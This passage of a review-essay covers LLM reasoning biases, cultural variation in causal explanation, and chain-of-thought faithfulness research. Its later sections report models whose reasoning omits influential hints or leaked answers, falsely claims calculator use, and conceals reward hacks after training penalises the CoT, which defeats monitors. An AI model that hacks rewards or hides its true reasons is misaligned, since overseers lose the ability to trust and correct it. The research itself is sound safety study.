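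In *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, a paper from the same competition, Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026) gave Meta's Llama 4 Maverick a few worked examples before each problem. The content effect rose from 3.83 to 10.11 when the examples included step-by-step reasoning. The comparison used only 200 problems, so some of the increase may be chance, but it shows that the large reductions in the Qwen models may not occur with every model and prompt.

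In *An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure* (2026), GPT-5 judged whether sets of statements in syllogistic form could all be true together. It was right about 255 of 256 sets in ordinary words, and about all of them when long strings of random symbols replaced the words. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that the latest commercial models no longer make the errors that earlier studies found on classic tests of human bias. Those tests are famous, though, and their answers may have been in the models' training text. Still, human-like bias in simple logic puzzles now looks like a weakness of small or older models, especially when they have to answer immediately.

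### Rules about cards and rules about duties

In another well-known puzzle, the psychologist Peter Wason's selection task, people see four cards, each with a number on one side and a letter on the other. The visible sides show 7, an even number, D and d. The rule is that a card with an odd number on one side has a capital letter on the other. To check the rule, people must turn over 7 and d, because only an odd number paired with a lowercase letter would break it. Fewer than 10 per cent of people choose those two cards, and many choose 7 and D.

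People do much better when the rule is about a duty. If nurses must wear gloves when blood is spilled, most can see that one should check the nurse who is near blood and the nurse who has no gloves on. Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave 80 problems of each kind to nine models that anyone can download, all from 2024 or 2025. Every model did better on duties. These are the results for three of them, without examples in the prompt:

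| Model | Arbitrary rules | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 70% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) | 60% | 99% |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 39% | 78% |

So the models resembled people in which problems they found harder, but they solved far more of the arbitrary ones than people usually do.

The models also made some of the same errors as people. When people choose D, they may be looking for a card that confirms the rule or just choosing the cards that the rule mentions. Researchers separate these explanations by adding the word "not" to the rule. If the rule is that odd numbers do *not* have a capital letter behind them, a D with an odd number behind it would break the rule instead of confirming it, yet people still tend to choose 7 and D. Abe and colleagues found broadly the same habit in the models. With rules about duties, OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss-20b wrongly chose a card that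 satisfied the second half of the rule 52.5 per cent of the time when the card matched the rule's wording, but only 7.5 per cent of the time when it did not.

The advantage for duties does not extend to all reasoning about them. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) compared inferences about what one must or may do with inferences about what is certain or possible. Psychologists commonly assume that people find the first kind easier, but which kind was easier for the models depended on the task. Even the best models were often inconsistent about whether "you must answer" implies "you may answer". In both kinds of reasoning, the subject matter of an inference also affected the models' answers.

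### Answers and the steps behind them

Similar answers do not show that a model and a person reached them in similar ways. The noisy-OR formula, for example, fits the answers of both. Dettki fitted it to all but one of the 11 tasks, used it to predict the answers to the remaining one, and repeated this for each task. The formula accounted for about 94 per cent of the variation in the students' answers and up to 99 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it describes only a pattern in the answers, and many different processes could produce that pattern, including recall of similar puzzles from textbooks.

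Dettki and colleagues worked only with prompts and answers. To show that a model actually computes with a leak and two strengths, researchers would have to swap activations between runs, as Feucht and colleagues did for months and sums.

Bertolazzi and colleagues found that when models reasoned in writing, the content effect fell sharply, but the directions for validity and plausibility in the models' activations overlapped about as much as before. Their account does not explain this. Something in the written reasoning must reduce the overlap's effect on the answer, but the researchers measured activations only at the last moment before the answer, so they could not see what happened during the reasoning. Akinfaderin and Diallo describe an earlier study that traced syllogisms through language models and found a mechanism for the logic itself, with other parts of the network adding information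 about what is believable. That would fit a model that can do the logic but whose answers are still sometimes affected by what is believable.

A model can reach a correct answer and still explain the logic wrongly. In the test of GPT-5 with ordinary words, the model also had to explain its decisions with a diagram of overlapping circles. The explanation was wrong for 16 of GPT-5's 255 correct decisions and for 90 of the 250 made by the smaller GPT-5-nano. Counting only correct decisions would have made the two models look almost equal.

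### When departing from people is a mistake

Most of the models followed the stated rules more closely than people did when judging causes, but some made the same errors as people when judging logic. Differences between the tests may explain part of this contrast. In the causal tasks, the models had little reason to favor any answer before reading the instructions, and the models' answers varied little between stories about economics, weather and society. In the syllogisms, the rules deliberately conflicted with what the models had learned about dogs and cats. A fairer comparison would need causal puzzles in which the stated causes contradict common knowledge, such as a story in which umbrellas cause rain.

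In the logic tests, validity has a fixed definition, so a model that rejects the argument about whales is mistaken even if most people would reject it too. The causal tasks have no such standard. Given that the borrower had missed a payment and that his car was fine, a model with a leak of zero would be certain that he had lost his job. That is correct in a puzzle with no other possible causes, but real borrowers also forget dates, change banks and get divorced, so the students' more cautious answers would be safer for a real lender. Dettki also notes that a low leak is not always best and that the right allowance for unmentioned causes depends on the situation. Her prompts gave the models no instruction about whether to consider such causes, so neither the models' answers nor the students' went against the instructions.

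Even in logic, researchers sometimes have to choose which rules to use as the standard. From "you may have an apple or a banana", most people infer that they may have an apple. The standard logic of permission does not allow this inference, but a model that failed to make it would miss what the speaker meant. Kartáč and colleagues had a similar problem with the sentence "it is not true that any flower is a plant". Their system interpreted it as "some flowers are not plants", but the competition's answer key followed Aristotle's logic and interpreted it as "no flowers are plants". The system's answers were counted as errors, though its reading is a natural one.

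The answer key was also sometimes wrong. Kartáč and colleagues' system was marked wrong 21 times on their practice data, but ten of those answers were correct. In one case, the key labeled as invalid the argument that all birds are flightless because all animals are flightless and all birds are animals.

The causal study's standard for "people" is just as open to question. It is based on the judgments of 48 students at one American university, and people elsewhere may judge causes differently.

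## How expectations about causes and reasons differ between cultures

If an employee keeps arriving late, one colleague may blame his laziness and another the bus service. Psychologists call an explanation dispositional if it refers to something about the person, and situational if it refers to the circumstances. Both may be true, and a full causal model would include both. But people usually name only one or two causes, and cultural psychologists have argued since the 1990s that which ones they name depends partly on where they grew up. If this is right, there is no single human standard for a machine to match, and the New York students in the causal puzzles are only one possible comparison group.

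### Character and circumstances

Morris and Peng (1994), in *Culture and Cause*, found that American and Chinese students saw different causes in social events but not in physical ones. English-language newspapers explained crimes more by the criminal's character, while Chinese-language newspapers explained the same crimes more by the circumstances. In a survey about recent murders, Chinese and American respondents also disagreed about whether a change in the killer's situation might have prevented the crime. People in the two countries may therefore also disagree about which counterfactual a lender should use to explain a decision to them.

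Choi, Nisbett and Norenzayan (1999) concluded that East Asians, like Westerners, explain behaviour by character. The two groups' explanations differ mainly because East Asians believe more strongly that circumstances matter, and the difference shows when those circumstances are easy to see.

Comparing countries cannot establish that culture causes a difference, because the United States and China also differ in politics, institutions and environment. *Are Hong Kongese Still Bicultural?* (Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales, 2025) describes a 1997 experiment that tried to solve this problem with an intervention. Hong and colleagues showed Hong Kong students, who had grown up with both Chinese and Western culture, American icons such as Mickey Mouse, Chinese icons such as the Great Wall, or neutral pictures such as clouds. The students then saw a picture of one fish swimming ahead of a group and rated,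 on a 12-point scale, how confident they were that the fish was leading the others, which is a dispositional explanation. The 2025 column reports the results of the first attempt to repeat the experiment, with 369 students.

| Pictures shown first | Average rating, 1997 | Average rating, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| American | 7.22 | 8.83 |
| Neutral | 6.74 | 8.73 |
| Chinese | 6.28 | 8.66 |

The gap between the American and Chinese pictures shrank from 0.94 points to 0.17, which chance could easily produce. Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales ran five more experiments, bringing the total to 2,671 people, and never reproduced the effect. Hong Kong has changed a lot since 1997, so its residents may no longer switch between two cultures as the original students seemed to. The failures weaken the evidence that culture itself causes Americans and Chinese to explain behaviour differently, but they do not show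 that the two groups explain it alike.

The contrast between East and West also leaves out most of the world. In *Neither Eastern nor Western*, Uskul, Kirchner-Häusler and colleagues compared eight Mediterranean groups, from Spain to Egypt, with people in Korea, Japan, Britain and the United States. The Mediterranean groups as a whole explained behaviour by character more than either the East Asians or the British and Americans did. They also said they were closely committed to their families and friends, so a strong sense of community does not always go with situational explanations. An earlier study found that Lebanese and Saudi participants gave situational explanations about as much as Japanese participants did. A developer could not safely use a country's general reputation to predict which kind of explanation its people would prefer.

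### Findings that seem to conflict

People from different cultures may also respond differently to conflicting evidence. Peng and Nisbett (1999), in *Culture, Dialectics, and Reasoning About Contradiction*, gave 102 students at the University of Michigan and 136 at Beijing University short research reports on five topics, such as whether smoking is linked to being thin. Some students read one finding on each topic, and others read two that seemed to conflict. The students rated their belief in each finding from 1 to 9.

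Both groups agreed on which finding in each pair was more plausible. But Americans who read both findings believed the plausible one more than those who read it alone. Chinese students who read both believed the plausible finding less, and the implausible one more, than those who read only one. Peng and Nisbett regard both patterns as prone to error, because each group believed one of the findings more after reading evidence against it.

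Peng and Nisbett chose findings that only seemed incompatible, so people in either group could think each was partly true without accepting a logical contradiction. The experiment therefore shows a difference in how people weigh evidence, not in whether they accept the laws of logic.

In another study, 32 Chinese and 34 American graduate students wrote about a conflict between mothers and daughters over values. Peng and Nisbett counted an answer as dialectical if it considered both sides and looked for a compromise. They classed 72 per cent of the Chinese answers as dialectical, compared with 26 per cent of the American ones.

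The same students also chose between two arguments that Aristotle was wrong to think heavier objects fall faster. In Galileo's argument, a light object joined to a heavy one should make the pair fall faster than the heavy object alone, because the pair weighs more, but also slower, because the light object holds the heavy one back. Since both cannot happen, Aristotle's assumption must be false. The other argument was that Aristotle had ignored surroundings such as wind and height. The students also chose between two arguments for the existence of God. On a scale from 0 to 4, the Chinese students' preference for the arguments from context averaged 2.22 and the Americans' 1.56. Only Galileo's argument exposes an inconsistency in Aristotle's assumption, whichever one a student preferred, so an explanation's appeal to its audience is not evidence that it is correct.

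Later researchers disagree about how well these results hold up. *Cultural Differences in Expectations of Change and Tolerance for Contradiction*, a 2010 review, says that substantial research had replicated the core finding. In *Do Easterners and Westerners Treat Contradiction Differently?*, Mercier, Zhang and colleagues (2015) revisited two of the experiments, added a new one, and found that Chinese and French participants behaved much alike. In *Dealing with contradiction in a communicative context*, Van der Henst and colleagues found that Japanese and French people both favoured their own opinion when someone challenged it. A general theory of East and West should apply to French participants even if they differ from Americans.

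*The Dialectical Self Around the World* (Spencer-Rodgers et al., 2026), the largest recent body of evidence on culture and contradiction, combined 139 studies of 23,629 people in 28 countries. The studies used a questionnaire about how far people see themselves as contradictory and changeable. South Korea, Taiwan, Japan, China and Hong Kong ranked highest, according to *East Asian countries lead the world in embracing contradiction and change* (Setionago, 2026). These rankings don't establish how people judge conflicting evidence, since someone who calls herself both shy and outgoing may still reject a weak research finding.

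### How rules affect the choice of a cause

Culture could also affect causal judgments without changing how anyone reasons, because people tend to name a rule-breaker as the cause, and rules differ between cultures. Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe discuss an example in *Cause and Norm* (2009). A receptionist keeps pens on her desk, which assistants may take but professors may not. An assistant and a professor each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. People tend to say that the professor caused the problem and the assistant did not.

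Suppose that there were two pens, and let *P* and *A* be 1 if the professor and the assistant take one:

problem ← *P* × *A*

The formula treats the professor and the assistant identically, and the receptionist would have had a pen if either had left theirs. With a morning when neither takes a pen as the baseline, the Shapley value would give each of them half the credit. The causal model therefore gives no reason to pick out the professor. Hitchcock and Knobe argue that people do so because, when they look for a cause, they first think about what would have happened if the abnormal event had gone normally. Here the abnormal event is the professor taking a pen, which broke the rule. Some psychologists think people in such experiments are really judging blame, but either way the causal model does not contain their answer.

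Hitchcock and Knobe's account predicts that people would name the assistant as the cause if the office had allowed professors to take pens and forbidden assistants to. People in societies with different rules could therefore name different causes while agreeing on every fact. The Finnish loan applicant would have got his loan if he had been either a woman or a Swedish speaker. Someone who thinks lenders may consider language but not gender would say that the lender refused him because he was a man, while someone with the opposite view would say it was because he spoke Finnish. Rerunning the lender's model could not settle their disagreement, because they already agree about what the model would do.

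### Changing the language of the prompt

Language models learn from text in many languages, so a model might follow Chinese habits of explanation in Chinese and American ones in English. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) and the Chinese company Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 (2025). In one task, the models read about an employee who was always late, then rated ten possible reasons. The researchers ran each model 100 times in each language.

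Chinese prompts lowered the average rating for reasons to do with Z himself from 4.74 to 4.68 on a seven-point scale, and raised the rating for collective reasons from 2.93 to 3.05. Both changes were in the same direction as in earlier studies of people. The effect sizes, *d*, were 0.23 and 0.34, where *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. A *d* of 0.23 means that a random answer from the lower group would be below one from the higher group about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no difference. The fall in ratings for reasons to do with Z came from ERNIE alone. In both languages, the models rated these reasons more than 1.6 points higher than collective ones, so language had little effect on the overall pattern of ratings.

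Other tasks gave different results. East Asians tend to mention more of the background when they describe a scene, but the models mentioned more objects in English than in Chinese (10.90 vs. 10.06, *d* = 0.36). Hu and colleagues suggest that this is because English prompts produce wordier answers.

The models also chose which two of three things belonged together, such as a seagull, the sky and a dog. East Asians more often pair the seagull with the sky, and Americans with the dog. The average score for the East Asian kind of pairing was almost the same in Chinese (7.10) and English (7.04), but the two models changed in opposite directions. The Chinese model, ERNIE, scored lower in Chinese (5.30) than in English (6.78), the reverse of the human pattern. The averages imply that the American model, GPT-4o, followed the human pattern, scoring about 8.9 in Chinese and 7.3 in English.

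Hu and colleagues conclude that the models have their own "machine culture", which reflects neither their makers' culture nor that of the prompt's language. Their results do show that neither of those cultures reliably predicts how the models respond. But they tested causal explanation with only one story, and running it hundreds of times cannot show how the models would explain other events.

A language can also affect how well a model follows a chain of causes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Under the Shadow of Babel*, built BICAUSE, a set of 400 short causal chains in matching Chinese and English versions. One chain says that a toaster heats, then bread toasts, then an aroma spreads. Chinese speakers usually state the cause first, while English speakers often start with the effect. The researchers therefore also wrote each chain backwards, beginning with the aroma, and tested how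 often models could name the final result. These are the percentages of correct answers for four of the eight models:

| Model | Chinese, cause first | Chinese, effect first | English, cause first | English, effect first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 91.2 | 76.8 | 91.0 | 88.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 88.5 | 81.5 | 95.8 | 93.8 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 93.5 | 95.5 | 93.2 | 95.5 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 92.2 | 96.2 | 95.5 | 97.0 |

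The smallest Qwen model lost 14 points when the Chinese chains began with the effect. Its attention, a measure of how much it draws on each part of the text, went mainly to the opening phrase, as if that were the cause. The researchers conclude that models absorb habits of reasoning from each language. But the larger Qwen models did slightly better with the unusual effect-first order, so the error looks more like a weakness of some small models than a Chinese way of reasoning. All four models date from 2023 or 2024.

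Newer models also fail to reproduce some differences between Chinese and English speakers. *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* (Wang, Chersoni and Huang, 2026) examines the use of "this" and "that", which tests local conventions of speech rather than causal reasoning. In one question, you and another person stand at opposite ends of a table with three plates of fruit on it. One of you asks for "this" or "that" plate to be eaten, and you have to say which fruit is left. When the other person said "this", 86 per cent of Chinese answers took it to mean the plate near that person, compared with 62.5 per cent of English answers. When you said "that", 52 per cent of Chinese answers took it to mean the plate at the far end, compared with 81.5 per cent of English answers.

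The researchers tested GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen3 Max, all from 2025. The models often answered that all the fruit was left, which people almost never did. The results show that language affected some of the models, although the researchers report no cultural differences between the models' Chinese and English answers. Gemini's answers were similar in both languages. But when the other person said "this", Claude chose only the fruit near that person in 60 per cent of Chinese runs and in no English ones, which was not how language changed people's answers.

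Telling a model which country to represent is no more dependable. In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, Luther and Brown (2025) gave models a values survey. GPT-4.1 came close to the published Chinese results when it answered in Chinese, but DeepSeek V3.1 stayed closer to the American results even when prompted in Chinese to reflect China. In *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025), they told eight models to reflect France, and all eight came closer to the American results than the French ones. A company that uses such an instruction to adapt its explanations could give French customers reasons that reflect American values.

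### Whose norms an explanation should follow

Researchers know little about how well explanations of AI decisions work outside the West. *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2024) reviews more than 200 studies in which people used such explanations. Most of the studies recruited only Western participants but drew conclusions about people in general. The review shows that designers have seldom checked whether their explanations work elsewhere, not that the explanations fail there.

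Peters and Carman argue that many popular designs are based on the false assumption that everyone wants the kind of explanation Westerners want. The pen example supports a stronger argument for giving reasons that fit local norms. Any short explanation leaves out most of the causes, and people use norms to decide which ones to keep. A developer who writes one explanation for the whole world therefore still follows somebody's norms, probably their own. An applicant may find that explanation hard to use if it leaves out the circumstances that people around her would ask about first.

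One argument for giving people in every culture the same explanation is that a model's reasons for a decision do not depend on who reads about them. Suppose a lender's letters mention personal conduct to applicants in Chicago and circumstances to applicants in Seoul. Two applicants with identical files would learn different things about the same decision, and could not easily tell whether the lender had treated them alike.

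The lender would also have to guess each applicant's culture. Even in Peng and Nisbett's study, which found a large difference, about a quarter of each group gave the kind of answer more typical of the other group. If the lender guessed from mother tongue, it would sort applicants by a characteristic that the Finnish regulator especially objects to in credit scoring.

Much of this dispute disappears if we separate changing an explanation from changing a decision. Imagine a model that refuses applicants who have both missed three payments and been in their current job for less than a year. It refuses a woman who missed her payments after the factory where she worked closed, and has since found a new job. The lender can truthfully give either the missed payments or the new job as the reason, since a change in either would have got her the loan. It could start with whichever reason she is likely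 to find more useful, as long as it also tells her the other.

But the lender cannot truthfully say that it refused her because the factory closed, since the model has no entry for the closure. The closure caused her missed payments, and her neighbours may consider it the real reason for her trouble. If people in her country think a factory closure should excuse missed payments, the lender has to change the model to take closures into account, because a more sympathetic letter would not reverse the refusal.

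People within a country disagree about norms, so fitting a decision to local norms also means choosing whose norms to follow. In Finland, a tribunal had to settle whether a lender could score people by gender. Explanations leave more room for compromise than decisions do. A lender could give every applicant the same list of facts that would have changed the decision and let them ask for more about any of those facts. Applicants could then use their own norms to decide which cause mattered most, so the lender would not have to guess those norms.

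## Whether a model's stated reasons match what produced its answer

A lender that makes its decisions with a language model can also ask the model to explain them. Leading models write a chain of thought before they answer and give reasons afterwards if asked. If this text were faithful, meaning it reported what produced the answer, opacity would largely stop being a problem. A refused applicant could read the reasons in plain language, and an auditor could search the reasons for a million decisions for the word "gender".

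People often misreport their own reasons, as shoppers did after choosing between identical stockings, and models learned to write explanations from text by people. John Pavlus writes in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) that scientists are far from settling what models do when they "reason", even though one model solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026.

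An explanation that a model writes after its answer cannot have caused that answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer, so the answer may depend on it, but the text can still leave out a factor that influenced the answer.

### Adding 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) checked an explanation that a model gave after its answer. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9).

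The researchers had traced a different method inside the model, with two parallel paths. One estimates the sum as "near 92". The other adds only the last digits, 6 and 9, which gives a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

To find these paths, the researchers trained a second network to imitate Claude's neurons. It uses 30 million features, many of which have meanings people can name, such as "ends in 9". They then drew a graph of how the features affected one another in producing the answer. Because the graph describes the imitation, they tested parts of it by changing activations in Claude itself. In one test, Claude was completing a citation to volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960, and the feature for 6 plus 9 helped it produce the year 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the year changed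 to 1998.

Claude might still have used the schoolbook method in the conversation and the unusual one only for a sum given on its own. So the researchers also drew the graph for the conversation, and found that the same features produced the answer 95.

Claude's explanation was partly right, since it combined the 6 and the 9. But in the steps Lindsey and colleagues traced, it used a rough estimate instead of carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They point out that the model learned to add and to explain addition through separate processes. It learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, and people who write about addition usually describe carrying.

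This is only one example, and the method behind it gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Still, it shows that an explanation can give a correct way to reach an answer and misdescribe how the model reached it.

### An answer worked out backwards

Lindsey and colleagues also traced three chains of thought. In one, the model needed the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed that it computed the square root of 64, as its text suggested. In another, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot work out directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation.

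In the third case, the user added that he had worked out the cosine problem by hand and got 4. The last step of the problem was to multiply the cosine by 5. The graph showed the model dividing 4 by 5 and then writing 0.8 as the cosine. The correct value is about 0.76. When the researchers changed the user's suggestion, the chain of thought changed to end at the new number. Changing the suggestion in the square-root problem did not change the model's final answer.

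### Planting a hint

Tracing features takes a lot of work, so most researchers test faithfulness from outside, by planting a cause and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the usual procedure. A model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. The hint might be that a Stanford professor favours that option, or that the model chose it in an earlier conversation. If the model switches to the hinted option, the researchers treat the hint as an influence on the answer and look for it in the chain of thought.

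faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers

Suppose a hint changes a model's answers to 40 out of 100 questions, and its reasoning acknowledges the hint in 10 of those 40. The acknowledgement rate is 25 per cent. The other 60 questions do not count, because there was no influence to report.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. In one version, they reordered the options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) recounts that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the option in that position but never mentioned the order in their explanations.

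Those models had no special training in reasoning. In 2025, a team led by Yanda Chen tested two models that did, and Young reports their rates as 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Further training that rewarded correct answers helped at first, but the gains soon levelled off, according to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026).

Young then ran the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Young had two judges decide whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. One was Claude Sonnet 4. The other searched for telltale phrases and sent unclear cases to a panel of three language models. These are the rates for five of the models:

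| Model | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B (Alibaba) | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash (ByteDance) | 39.7% | 37.1% |

Across all 12 models, the rate was 69.7 per cent according to the first judge and 82.6 per cent according to the second. Qwen3.5-27B ranks either first or fourth of the five for faithfulness, depending on the judge. Even by the stricter judge, DeepSeek-R1 scored almost twice as high as in 2025. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the judge accepted more kinds of acknowledgement. A faithfulness rate therefore depends on the model, the hints and the judge, so these figures don't show that models became more faithful between 2025 and 2026.

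The differences between hints are more informative, because the same judge, Claude Sonnet 4, scored them all. It classed the reasoning as acknowledging 79.4 per cent of influential hints that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 53.9 per cent of those that cited a professor and 35.5 per cent of those that cited the model's own earlier answer. An auditor who relied on written reasoning would have missed deference to an expert or to a past decision more often than the use of stolen answers. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), a test of 15 models, found that how often the reasoning mentions a preference also depends on how directly the prompt states it, and on whether it appears in the user's message or in data returned by a software tool.

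Most customers read a model's reply and not its chain of thought. In Young's tests, a rough keyword search found the hint in about 87.5 per cent of chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. A lender that passed on only the reply could therefore leave out the sentence that explained the decision.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* mentions a warning from other researchers that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. This could happen if an unsure model changes its answer whenever the wording changes and sometimes lands on the hinted option by chance. The test would then count its reasoning as unfaithful for omitting a hint that had no effect. Hint tests could also understate unfaithfulness, since reasoning that mentions the hint may omit other causes of the answer.

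### Contradictory answers, each with an argument

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting anything in the prompts. They asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. The models sometimes answered yes to both questions, or no to both, and each time gave an argument that looked coherent. The rate was as high as 13 per cent among commercial models, but 0.37 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering.

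If both answers are yes, at least one of the arguments must be wrong. A careless slip could explain that, but the contradictions were systematic, which is evidence of unfaithfulness. Arcuschin and colleagues found preliminary signs that the models were biased towards yes or towards no, and that their arguments served to justify the bias. They also found models using subtly illogical steps that made a guess at a hard mathematics problem look like a rigorous proof.

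The same Claude model acknowledged only a quarter of the hints that influenced it, yet almost never contradicted itself here. These results are compatible because the hint test counts only answers changed by a planted hint, while the contradiction test covers ordinary questions, most of which contain nothing to mislead a model. The 25 per cent rate therefore does not mean that three quarters of a model's everyday explanations are false.

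Contradictions also reveal only some of the failures. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found others by changing prompts, including reasoning that names no false cause but doesn't let a reader predict what the model will do. In one case, a prompt about an alternative history contradicted President Wilson's historical neutrality. In 27 of 30 runs, the reasoning included a plan for the geopolitics but nothing about how the model would portray Wilson. In the other three, the model treated his neutrality as a fact in its reasoning.

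### Penalising what a model writes

Training can widen the gap between what a model does and what it writes. Developers often train models on tasks that a program grades, and a model may learn reward hacks, which earn a high grade without doing the task properly. For example, it might write code that recognises the grader's tests and prints the expected results. Developers can catch this if the model's chain of thought openly plans it. But if they penalise such plans during training, the model can avoid the penalty by continuing to hack while leaving the plan out of its text.

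In its October 2026 safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google analysed an existing training run to estimate what happens when training also grades a model's reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures. During the run, open mentions of hacking in the reasoning fell by 61 per cent, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 per cent, and the share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a similar run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so grading the reasoning probably caused the drop.

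The 61 per cent refers to how often hacking-related terms appeared, not to the number of hacks the model disclosed. Suppose the model made 1,000 hacks at the start and disclosed 888. If the number of hacks grew in line with the signs of hacking, it would have made 1,260 by the end and disclosed about 801, a fall of only 10 per cent. A developer who monitored the reasoning by searching for those terms would have seen a large apparent improvement while the hacking increased.

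The run was small and did not produce a commercial model. But *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic accidentally exposed the chain of thought to grading in about 8 per cent of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, in at least the company's second such incident.

Models can fail to disclose their hacks even when their reasoning is not graded. Chen's team rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers and did not penalise their reasoning. The models learned to exploit the hints but mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time, according to Young.

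### When the answer depends on the written steps

Some researchers reply that these tests mostly use questions a model can answer without writing out its reasoning. On a hard problem, the model needs the written steps, which makes them harder to fake. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies that found that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model's performance depends on it.

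Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by changing that reasoning. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) cut chains of thought off after each sentence and asked the model to answer from what remained. If a model already gives its final answer after two sentences out of ten, the other eight probably did not help to produce it. How much the answer depended on the reasoning varied widely between tasks. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* describes a 2026 study in which models often kept writing long after their answer was fixed.

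Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, altered steps instead of removing them. They took correct solutions by Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, and planted an error in one step, for example by changing a number or ruling out the right option. They deleted everything after that step and made the model continue from there. These are the results for three standard sets of questions:

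| Questions | Model's usual accuracy | Continuations that followed the error to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The mathematics solutions had errors in their numbers and operations, while the others had false claims in words, so the type of error might have caused the difference. Jia and Mu tested this by swapping the error types. Numerical errors in hard arithmetic problems led to a wrong answer 64.5 per cent of the time, while verbal errors in school mathematics did so only 6.5 per cent of the time. The difficulty of the problem mattered far more than the type of error.

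On easy problems, then, the written steps had little effect on the answer, and checking them would have revealed little about where it came from. On hard problems, the steps often helped determine the answer. But the rates of wrong answers understate how much models use the text, because a model that notices and corrects a planted error is also using what it reads. Jia and Mu could not reliably measure how often this happened. They used a language model to sort the recoveries, and the share it classified as silently ignoring the error ranged from 4 to 89 per cent, depending on the instructions they gave it.

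Jia and Mu found that a model specially trained in reasoning followed planted errors less often, while *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* describes experiments in which such models relied on their written steps more than larger models without that training did. These findings appear to conflict, but both could be true if the specially trained models read their steps closely enough to detect the errors.

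A written step can also affect the answer without being faithful. In the cosine problem, the model multiplied the 0.8 it had written by 5 to get 4, so the answer probably depended on that step. But the text did not show that the 0.8 came from the user's suggestion.

The reply also applies to fewer problems as models improve. Jia and Mu tested small models from 2024 and early 2025, and problems that were hard for those models may be easy for newer ones such as Claude Mythos 5.2, which depends less on writing out its reasoning. A credit decision may never have needed written steps, since a model could weigh an applicant's age and address before writing anything.

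### Which formats help people find errors

Even when a model's stated reasoning helped produce its answer, that reasoning is useful as an explanation only if people can follow it and notice when it goes wrong. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six formats for presenting a model's reasoning. They had GPT-5 solve problems in arithmetic, logic and factual research in all six formats, and kept only the problems it solved correctly every time. They then planted one error in some of the solutions. Fifty adults, recruited in university classes, looked for errors and later chose the format they liked best.

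| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms on correct reasoning | Found the step with the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Majority vote of several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

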